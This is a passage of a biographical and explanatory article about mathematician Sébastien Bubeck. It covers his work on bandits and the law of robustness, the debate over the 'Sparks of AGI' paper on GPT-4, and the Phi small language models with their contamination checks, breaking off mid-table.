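# Sébastien Bubeck: from Microsoft Research to OpenAI, and the case for "sparks" of general intelligence

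## From bandit problems and convex optimization to language models

Sébastien Bubeck is a French-American mathematician who works on machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs improve from data. He spent a decade at Microsoft, where he led work on the Phi family of small language models, and left in October 2024 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Outside his field, people know him mainly as lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The paper examined an early version of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. An LLM is a neural network that is trained to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write code and reason in words. "Sparks" argued that GPT-4 showed the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

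According to the Computer History Museum's short profile *Sébastien Bubeck*, the paper set off a debate among scientists and in the general press. The claim probably carried more weight because Bubeck came from the side of the field where people prove theorems. As late as December 2018, he said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that the artificial intelligence in the media "doesn't exist yet", and he worried about a research culture built on claims with no mathematical basis.

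### Career to 2022

Bubeck studied at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, near Paris. By his own account, he wanted to work on the mathematics of the brain, found that no such subject existed, and noticed machine learning instead. According to the speaker's note for his early talk *The linear bandit problem*, he then earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Lille 1 under Rémi Munos, won the 2010 Jacques Neveu prize for the best French thesis in probability or statistics, and held a postdoctoral post in Barcelona with Gábor Lugosi.

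Bubeck then spent three years as an assistant professor at Princeton. Later, during a semester at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he met the probabilist Yuval Peres of Microsoft and discovered theoretical computer science, which he has described as a second calling. He joined the Theory Group at Microsoft Research in 2014, according to the biography for his University of Washington lecture *First Contact* (2023), and rose to head the Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond.

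### Bandits and regret

In the 2018 podcast, Bubeck advised young researchers to become the world expert on one narrow question. His own was the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit" in American slang. A player has T coins and faces K machines, or arms. In each round the player puts one coin into one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. The player has to spend some coins finding out which machine is good (exploration) and the rest on the machine that looks best so far (exploitation).

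Herbert Robbins, who popularized the problem in the 1950s, had clinical trials in mind, with treatments as arms and patients as rounds. Online advertising became a large commercial use in the early 2000s. A website owner has to pick one advertisement for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicks on that one.

Regret is the reward a player loses by not always playing the best arm. In his lecture slides *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck (2017) defined it as the number of rounds times the best arm's average payout, minus the player's expected total. If the best arm pays an average of 0.60 per round and the player can expect to collect 5,700 over 10,000 rounds, the regret is 300.

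That definition suits the stochastic version, where each machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution. In the adversarial version, an opponent sets the payouts each round and may react to the player's past choices, so the player can't be sure that a machine that has paid well will keep doing so. Regret then compares the player's total payout with that of the best single machine in hindsight.

When Bubeck was a doctoral student, the known upper and lower bounds on the best achievable worst-case regret didn't match. Peter Auer and colleagues had shown in the 1990s that no strategy can guarantee a regret below √(KT)/20, and that a strategy called EXP3 guarantees a regret of at most 2.7 × √(KT log K). EXP3 keeps a running estimate of each arm's total reward and draws arms at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially in those estimates. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ by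 a factor of √(log K), and nobody knew which one grew at the right rate.

In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck proved in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* that regret can match the lower bound. They replaced the exponential with a power function, which reduces the probability of choosing a poor-looking arm less steeply, and showed that regret then grows as √(KT), with no logarithmic factor. The paper won the best student paper award at COLT, the main conference on learning theory.

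With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the new rate gives √100,000, or about 316, while the old factor raises this to about 480. But the constants matter in practice. Audibert and Bubeck reported a constant of 15 for a version of their adversarial strategy, against 2.7 for EXP3, so with ten arms the older guarantee was still better, at about 1,300 against 4,700. Their achievement was finding the true rate of growth, which theorists had been looking for.

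If one arm always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, the adversarial strategies that Audibert and Bubeck analyzed still lose about √(KT), far more than necessary in such an easy game. They therefore wrote a separate strategy for the stochastic version, which left open whether one strategy could do well in both. A decade later, Bubeck's blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) reported a "stunning twist". Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin had proved that a strategy from the 2009 family, with the right setting, does well in both versions at once.

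### Convex optimization

Bubeck's second subject was optimization, the search for the input that makes some function (a cost, or a model's error) as small as possible. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that uses only the slope at the current point can find the best answer.

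His textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014), published in a journal series in 2015, collects the main theorems on how fast convex optimization methods can be. In the basic setting, a method can obtain the function's slope at any chosen point but has no other information about the function. The theory provides a method for this setting and a proof that no other method needs substantially fewer queries. Several standard machine learning tools of the time, including support vector machines and ridge regression, are convex problems.

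Bubeck combined his work on bandits and convex optimization to study a question open since 2004, which was how low a player's regret can be with infinitely many arms if the losses across them form a convex function. He and colleagues at Microsoft first proved that regret of order √T is possible over T rounds, but they did not find a method that achieves it. In later work starting in 2016, he, Yin Tat Lee and Ronen Eldan developed an efficient method.

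None of this covers neural networks, because their error functions are not convex, and the textbook expressly leaves out the use of convex methods on non-convex problems. Engineers still used convex methods to train neural networks. One of the most practical was momentum, which Yurii Nesterov developed for convex functions and which reuses information from earlier steps. Bubeck said in the 2018 Microsoft Research podcast that "we don't really understand why momentum is working there".

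### The law of robustness

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The classical rule is that fitting n data points takes about n parameters, just as a straight line, which has two, can pass through any two points. Modern networks have far more parameters than that, and theorists wanted to know what the extra ones were for.

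In 2019 Bubeck and colleagues were studying adversarial examples, inputs that a network gets badly wrong after someone changes them very slightly, such as a picture of a giraffe that it labels a gerbil. While trying to prove theorems about this weakness, they realized that it was connected to the network's size. "Scale imposed itself on us," Bubeck said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022). He saw this as an opportunity, because the field needed to understand scale anyway. With Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj, he conjectured a law for two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke then proved the general theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

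Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means a smooth function, which slight changes to a picture cannot upset. Suppose there are n examples, each made of d numbers (the pixels of an image, say), and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the examples to an error clearly below the noise in the labels, then, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors,

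Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

With p = n, the classical number of parameters, the right-hand side is √d, or 28 for a 784-pixel image. Reducing it to 1 requires p = nd, which is 784 times as many parameters. A small model can still fit the data, but only with a jagged function.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The model depends smoothly on its parameters, and no parameter is enormous (each is at most polynomial in n and d).
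- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This is a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as the Gaussian: any smooth function of a random input takes nearly the same value almost everywhere.
- The labels contain some noise, a part that the inputs cannot explain.

The short proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing any data, and random labels of +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function stays near its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot output +1 on a large share of them and −1 on another large share. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) substantially different functions. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law. The bound cannot be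 improved much when L is constant, because Bubeck and Sellke also described a smooth function, a sum of small bumps centered on the data points, that fits everything with n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results on real images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They called the comparison "highly speculative". In earlier experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, networks trained to resist adversarial changes jumped from about 10% to about 90% accuracy under attack at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an "effective" dimension of between 15 and 150. With that dimension, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while the classical rule requires tens of thousands. The fit is loose, since networks reached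 90% accuracy well below the supposed minimum, but the classical rule is further off. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under attack, whereas the law concerns how smoothly a network fits its training data.

For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet then had between 100 million and 1 billion, and Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because nobody had built one large enough. Their estimate depends heavily on the dimension of the data, which they guessed was a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in each image. They also cited an outside estimate of only about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks.

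So the theorem is solid, but its application to real data is much less so. It also sets only a lower limit, so size is necessary for a smooth fit but may not be enough. An engineer can avoid this limit by stopping the training before the error falls below the noise. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization", the ability to handle new cases, but this was an opinion that the proof does not cover. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's largest conferences, according to TWIML AI's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry with Sebastian Bubeck* (2022). Others have since extended the result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the second condition, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covered further cases, including data points that depend on one another.

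### From scale to language models

The law of robustness gave one reason why neural networks might have to be large. It did not explain why large networks were good at anything, which became the pressing question with language models. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

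By 2022 Bubeck's group was running experiments in this area, including a project called Lego. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month of GPT-4's release, he described the idea of training one network on systems of linear equations with three unknowns, and a second on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. By his account, the second did much better and could handle four or five unknowns, while the first could not. On the classical view, the second should have done worse because it had more to fit. Bubeck's explanation was that varied data forces a network to develop general components that it can recombine. The difference in scores alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

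GPT-4 then changed his research program. He said in the same interview that AGI had been an "unachievable dream" to him before he used the model, and that he now thought the existing tools of machine learning "almost irrelevant" to systems of this kind. He proposed to study them as physicists study matter, with small controlled experiments and simplified mathematical models. Proof remained part of the plan but now came second to observing what a finished system could do.

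Anyone studying such a system by observation has to find a fair way to test it. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A score means little if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a fault known as benchmark contamination. Bubeck's example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google. Its files contained a hidden code so that anyone could check whether a model had seen them, and GPT-4 knew the code. This shows that some text containing the code was in the training data, which is enough to make the scores suspect, but it doesn't prove Bubeck's conclusion that the model had seen all of BIG-bench.

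The other difficulty is that definitions of AGI vary, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that METR dates to 2018. A 1997 definition covers systems that rival the human brain and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation. The choice of definition can decide the argument. A program that converses sensibly on any subject might count as general under a loose definition but fail OpenAI's, because it cannot work on its own or do most paid jobs better than people can.

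## The 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" and the talks about it

### Early access to GPT-4

GPT-4 reached Bubeck and his colleagues half a year before the public saw it. In September 2022, a few Microsoft staff watched a demonstration of the model in Redmond, according to the This American Life radio program *Greetings, People Of Earth*, which interviewed several of the researchers. One of them was Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, who was worried about how much money the company was investing in the technology. GPT-4 picked the right answer to a biology exam question and correctly explained it as a chain of causes. Lee did not believe it, because he thought a "correlation machine" could not follow cause and effect.

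A limited number of employees then received access, on condition of secrecy. Bubeck's team was working on adding the model to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reported that they had access for six months. They had the model before OpenAI fine-tuned it for release, that is, trained it further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. This version took in and produced only text, and had not been trained on images.

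A small group met every Friday to compare results, and fourteen researchers eventually wrote the paper. Some of them were skeptical at first. Ronen Eldan, who had worked with Bubeck on bandit problems, compared language models to someone who has picked up just enough jargon to bluff through a few minutes of conversation with an expert. He changed his mind after long mathematical discussions with GPT-4.

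The researchers distrusted benchmarks as a way to test GPT-4 because they did not know what was in its training data, which might have included the test questions. In the March 2023 Microsoft Research podcast, Bubeck added that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and that many of the abilities that interested him involve tasks with no single right answer. For instance, if a benchmark compares a model's film review with one that a person wrote, the model may lose marks for writing a different review, even a better one.

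The researchers made up new tasks, which gave some protection against memorized answers. But there were no earlier scores to compare the results with, and the same people wrote the questions and judged the answers.

### The claim and its definition of intelligence

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks in fields including mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, without special prompting. They described its results as "strikingly close to human-level performance" and concluded that one could reasonably view the model as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system".

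"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" makes a weaker claim than its title might suggest. It says that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as a general intelligence with parts missing. It also groups GPT-4 with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM as models with "more general intelligence than previous AI models", which treats generality as a matter of degree.

The first version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994. They described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. Schreiner reported in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the technology site The Decoder, that the team took AGI to mean a system at the human level. Unlike OpenAI's definition, this one does not mention economically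 valuable work. GPT-4 did not meet it, because planning and learning were among its clearest weaknesses.

### What the researchers tried

The best-known test began when Bubeck woke up one night and wondered whether a model trained only on text could draw. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures in mathematical documents. GPT-4 wrote code that compiled into a picture of a unicorn with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a yellow triangle on top. The drawing was crude, but all the parts were in the right places.

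Ece Kamar, a co-author, suspected that GPT-4 had memorized code for a unicorn. So the researchers deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first. They told GPT-4 that the code drew a unicorn and asked it to add the missing horn, and it put the horn on the head.

This second step is better evidence than the drawing. If GPT-4 had relied on a memorized picture, it would have put the horn in the wrong place, so it must have worked out from the code which shape was the head. It is less clear what this shows about understanding, because GPT-4 had probably read many descriptions of unicorns and a lot of code for other figures, and it may have combined the two. Combining them is a real ability, and arguably a large part of what people mean by understanding, but a single example doesn't show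 how far that ability extends.

In another test, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The answer from ChatGPT, the older system, was to balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer put the book at the bottom and the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, followed by the laptop, the bottle, and the nail on the bottle cap, pointing up. According to a 2023 New York Times article, also published in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, GPT-4's answer also included a warning not to crack the eggs and an instruction to place the laptop with its screen facing down.

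GPT-4's answer accounts for eggs being fragile and books being flat. The comparison with ChatGPT is useful because both systems were given the same question and ChatGPT plainly failed. But a single answer from each model is little evidence of how often GPT-4 would get such questions right.

Lee gave GPT-4 a puzzle about what people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Where does each of them think the cat is when they come back? GPT-4 correctly answered the basket for John and the box for Mark. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they are not sentient. ChatGPT had done badly on such questions. The result is weaker evidence than the unicorn, because the puzzle is a variant of a well-known one and the training data may well have contained others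 like it. Lee still declined to say that GPT-4 truly understood. Bubeck went further in the podcast and said he could not distinguish its grasp of other people's thoughts from an adult's.

To test coding, the group gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. By Bubeck's account, GPT-4 passed all of them easily, and on the Amazon interview it scored higher than every human user of the website that offered the test. He called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding", but warned that the interview result was misleading. Interviewers don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow because they assume it, and GPT-4 would not have remembered.

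### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 was terrible at tic-tac-toe. It could solve some Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then add two numbers incorrectly. When the researchers asked where to find the McDonald's at the Seattle airport, it confidently named gate C2, although the restaurant was at B3. False statements that a model presents as fact are known as hallucinations. Bubeck said that a second copy of GPT-4 could catch many of them when it had the source text, as it would for a summary, but he did not know how to fix errors like the airport one.

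The most serious weakness was in planning. Bubeck's favorite example in the podcast was an arithmetic equality:

3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588.

The task is to change one digit on the left so that the result becomes a specified number. Suppose the result has to rise by 27, to 615. A person can check how much changing each digit adds. Raising the 3 by one adds 7, and raising the 7 beside it adds 3. Raising the 1 in 21 adds 27, so the answer is to change 21 to 22. Nobody can solve this reliably without trying some options before answering. GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random, tried it and failed. It then kept making mistakes that supported its first choice.

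Bubeck traced this to word-by-word generation. GPT-4 had no separate place to try out an idea and discard it. Once it had written a wrong digit, the failure became "part of its truth", as Bubeck put it, and the model continued as if the digit were correct.

The same account explains why written-out steps helped with arithmetic. Writing down each step of a long calculation lets a model use the earlier results, instead of having to produce the first digit of the answer before any intermediate result is on the page. Bubeck said that accuracy improved when the researchers asked GPT-4 to print every step, but that the model very often skipped one. He thought that predicting the next word might be good enough for training, and that the problem was in generation, where a system needs some way to plan and to go back over its mistakes. In the paper, he and his colleagues also raised the possible need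 for a new paradigm "that moves beyond next-word prediction". Later reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer, address much the same weakness.

When the podcast host asked what was missing for AGI in the full sense, Bubeck said memory and learning. GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next, so a programmer who explained a new software tool to it one day would have to explain it again the next. Nobody could easily teach it a new concept without retraining it, either. With both abilities, he said, he would count it as AGI with capital letters. He did not require a body, and he did not expect a general intelligence to cope with every environment or act optimally, since people do neither.

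Bubeck saw the discovery of new knowledge as a separate test for future systems. GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. He thought it plausible that a later system would, and he imagined a GPT-5 that proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI systems have since proved theorems that were open in 2023, and by late 2026 models were far better than GPT-4 at coding. The 2023 results are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and they matter mainly as evidence for what Bubeck claimed at the time.

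### "First Contact" and the podcast

Bubeck presented the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2023, in a talk called "First Contact", a science fiction term for contact with another intelligence, here one made by people. In the abstract, he promised to discuss "whether artificial INTELLIGENCE has arrived" (capitals in the original). He told the audience about an early request to GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof was sound and the poem was good, and he recalled thinking "What is going on?" Bubeck repeated the lecture at the University of Washington in April, and the hosts did not record it, at his request.

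Bubeck made his strongest statements on the podcast. Researchers had taken adversarial examples, which he knew from his work on robustness, as a sign that older image-recognition networks had no concept of a cat. But he said the unicorn made it clear to him that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". That goes beyond the paper's main claim, which was about GPT-4's performance and how one could reasonably view the system.

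He also offered a hypothesis about where the ability came from. When engineers train a network to classify photographs, its first layers come to detect edges without being designed to, because edges are a useful way to describe images. Bubeck suggested that GPT-4's training text was so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure that could unify it, so the network had to become intelligent to predict the text well. He admitted that this was "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years or decades finding out whether it was correct. The paper's tests do not help much with this question, because they show what the finished model could do, and a good result is compatible with many accounts of what happened during training.

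Bubeck thought GPT-4 had a different kind of intelligence from that of humans, because it could do Olympiad mathematics but also made elementary mistakes. He hoped that having this second example would make human intelligence easier to define.

### Objections

Critics responded within weeks. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Wired that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". The university's Siebel School repeated the remark in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer worried that people who hear that a system is highly intelligent might trust it even when it is deeply flawed.

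A more basic problem was that outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the researchers had used a version of GPT-4 that the public never received. Microsoft said that the released version was less powerful, so if an outsider asked the released version for a unicorn and got a worse one, this would not count against the paper. Microsoft's explanation may well have been true, but it made the specific results impossible to check. Later models have made the general claim about ability much easier to believe, but the original experiments still can't be repeated.

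The secrecy of the training data caused a similar difficulty. Bubeck conceded that his group did not know exactly what GPT-4 had been trained on, but he was sure that there was no TikZ unicorn online, and he cited follow-up experiments such as the missing horn. This is a good reply for the unicorn, but it is less convincing for tasks that resemble common exam questions or puzzles, where the group had no comparable check.

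The introduction to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" calls the paper's approach subjective and informal, and concedes that it may not satisfy the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation, as Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out to The New York Times. Kamar told the newspaper that the behaviors were "not always consistent". A striking example can prove that a model can do something at least once, which refutes a critic who says that it never could. But it cannot establish a success rate, and "close to human-level performance" is partly a claim about rates. Bubeck and his colleagues did put special emphasis on looking for limitations, so they did not select only successes.

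Sap also accused large companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Microsoft had a clear interest in the result because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was putting GPT-4 into Bing. The commentary *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence in GPT-4* followed the company's name with "conflict of interest? what's that?" in parentheses. In the article that Khaleej Times carried, Bubeck and Lee said they were unsure how to describe the system's behavior and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture the imagination of other researchers. Bubeck was less careful on Twitter than in the paper, announcing that "the sparks of #AGI have been ignited".

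Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who later debated Bubeck in public, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute read out that announcement in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023). Bender had only skimmed the 154-page paper, but she looked up the source cited for its definition of intelligence. It was an editorial by Linda Gottfredson in The Wall Street Journal, published during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and social class. The editorial's signatories asserted that the average IQs of racial groups differ and that IQ tests are not biased against Black Americans. Bender called this flat-out racism and was astonished to find it cited in a paper on AI.

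According to Live Science's *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, only an earlier version of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" cited the 1994 editorial, and the current version has a preliminary definition with no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience. Removing the citation dealt with the complaint about the source, but it left the paper without a well-sourced account of what general intelligence is. The removal did not affect the test results, since none of them depended on the editorial.

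Bender's stronger objection was that the tests lack construct validity, meaning nobody has shown that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A bar exam may be a useful test of a future lawyer because it samples knowledge that a lawyer will need, but the same score doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for a language model. Bubeck had made nearly the same point about job interviews and took it as a reason to invent new tasks, but the new tasks have the same problem. A sensible plan for stacking eggs is a sign of general ability in a person because people who can make one tend to have many other skills. The paper needed to establish, among other things, whether this is also true of a language model. Its best evidence was that GPT-4 did well in many unrelated fields.

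Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that systems like GPT-4 were powerful, but thought it was unclear whether anything like human reasoning or common sense produced their text. She also disliked treating AI and people as rivals in a game show. Other researchers argued that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world. Bubeck answered in the podcast that he saw no problem with a general intelligence that lives only in the digital world. They disagreed about the definition of general intelligence, so further tests of GPT-4 could not have settled the matter.

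Psychologists have argued about general intelligence for far longer than AI researchers have. They call it *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers held their own debate largely without reference to that literature. Some have tried to define AGI more precisely. In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed rating systems separately on how well they do a task (depth) and how many kinds of task they can do (breadth). In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues used a psychological theory of human abilities to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

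Better definitions have not produced agreement. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes a Nature commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. Their claim omits the 2023 paper's qualifiers "early" and "incomplete". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues replied that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often easy to game, with real-world flexibility.

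## The Phi small models and the 2024 move to OpenAI

Bubeck's law of robustness was an argument for large neural networks. But in 2023 his group at Microsoft began studying how much of a large model's ability a small one could gain from better data. This work does not conflict with the law, which applies to a fixed set of training examples, because the group wanted to change the examples.

Most progress in language models then came from scale. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves fairly predictably as engineers add parameters, text and computing power, but those laws assume that the sort of text stays the same. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had shown how much the sort of text matters. They trained a model with only 10 million parameters on synthetic short stories, meaning stories written by another AI model, and it produced coherent English, as Li, Bubeck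 and colleagues (2023) recounted in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. The Phi models apply the same idea to harder skills. They are language models with few enough parameters to run cheaply, and they learn partly or mostly from synthetic text.

### The phi-1 recipe

The first Phi model, phi-1, writes short Python programs. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, including Bubeck, argued that ordinary code makes poor teaching material. Many files depend on other files, do little more than set constants, or bury the interesting part in a badly documented function. The researchers conjectured that a model would learn better from text with the qualities of a good textbook, and they assembled that text in three steps.

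The researchers first filtered 35 million existing Python files and samples, containing over 35 billion tokens, from a public code collection and the programmers' forum StackOverflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The researchers then trained a much cheaper program to predict the ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. To test the filter, they trained a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, separately on the unfiltered and filtered code. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, the model's score stalled at 12% with the unfiltered code but reached 18% with the filtered code in less than half as many training steps.

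Next, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. A language model that gets the same request many times tends to write the same book with minor changes, so they varied the topic and intended audience across requests. Adding the textbooks raised the small test model's score from 18% to 20%.

The last dataset was about 880,000 exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, totaling 180 million tokens. Each is a description of a function followed by its code. To vary these exercises, the researchers specified the functions' names.

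The full phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. It trained on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, which took under four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Training on the exercises took another seven hours. On HumanEval, it solved 29% of the problems before training on the exercises and 50.6% afterward, counting only its first attempt at each. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, it solved 55.5%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, solved 34% of HumanEval, or 41% with a special prompt. GPT-3.5, which had written the textbooks, solved 47%, and GPT-4 solved 67%.

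The exercises were a small part of the data but produced the biggest improvement. Gunasekar and colleagues found that training on them also helped phi-1 write programs that use graphics libraries such as Pygame, which the exercises don't cover. This suggests that the model had learned more than a test format, though the evidence is a few selected examples. phi-1 was limited to Python, and grammatical mistakes in a request made its answers much worse.

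### From phi-1.5 to phi-3

phi-1.5 kept the size and design of phi-1 but moved from code to common sense. Li and colleagues added roughly 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text, on 20,000 topics in areas such as science, daily activities and what other people think. By writing code for the answers, phi-1.5 solved 40% of GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, while Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters solved 15%. A version of phi-1.5 that learned only from filtered web pages and code scored below 3%, so the synthetic text clearly made the difference on this test. It did less for general knowledge. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, phi-1.5 scored 38% and Llama 2 scored 45%.

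Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented phi-2 at the company's Ignite conference, as a photograph in Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* shows. The model has 2.7 billion parameters, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it performed as well as models 25 times larger trained on ordinary data. Developers outside Microsoft built *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, by training phi-2 further on 28 billion tokens of Dutch. They chose phi-2 because it was the best model under 3 billion parameters at the time.

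In April 2024, Microsoft released phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that scored 69% on MMLU, against 71% for GPT-3.5. A compressed 1.8-gigabyte version ran offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens per second. The training method had changed considerably since phi-1. Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, up from about 50 billion, and most of the early training used filtered web pages.

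According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the team also began using the filter to remove facts, such as the result of a particular Premier League soccer match, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. This hurt phi-3-mini's performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 64% and GPT-3.5 scored 86%.

### Were the scores real?

Synthetic exercises make benchmark contamination harder to rule out. GPT-3.5's training data may have included the test questions, and the model could then generate exercises that paraphrase them, which a search for identical phrases would miss. Outsiders could not easily check for this because Microsoft withheld some details of how it generated the data, for proprietary reasons.

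Gunasekar and colleagues ran an unusually demanding test for overlap between phi-1's training exercises and HumanEval. An ordinary search for shared phrases found four matches, all false alarms. The researchers then compared the meaning and structure of the code, deleted every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, and retrained phi-1. They repeated this with progressively looser definitions of resemblance, deleting between 42,500 and 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises.

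Phi-1 still scored 50.6% after the lightest pruning and 45.1% after the heaviest, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with its special prompt. The researchers concluded that phi-1 still won "by a large margin", which is generous for the heaviest pruning, where it solved 74 problems to StarCoder's 68.

In that last result, phi-1's whole lead came from the kinds of problems its original exercises had covered, even though the researchers had deleted the matching exercises before retraining it. By the loosest definition of a match, 116 of the HumanEval problems had one among the original exercises and 48 had none. The retrained phi-1 solved 61 of the 116, compared with 53 for StarCoder, and 13 of the 48, compared with 15 for StarCoder. A difference of two problems out of 48 is too small to show that StarCoder was better.

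A second check gave a similar result. A separate team with no access to the exercises wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues called phi-1's score significantly higher, but its lead was only one point, down from 17 on HumanEval. In both checks, phi-1 roughly matched a model twelve times its size, which is still remarkable but doesn't support the claim that it was better.

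The main independent test came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k. A model that has really learned grade-school math should score about the same on both sets.

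This only works if the new problems are no harder, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

The study's later version gives these results, in percent. The last column shows the same comparison with a different prompt. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

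| Model | GSM8k (old) | GSM1k (new) | Drop | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
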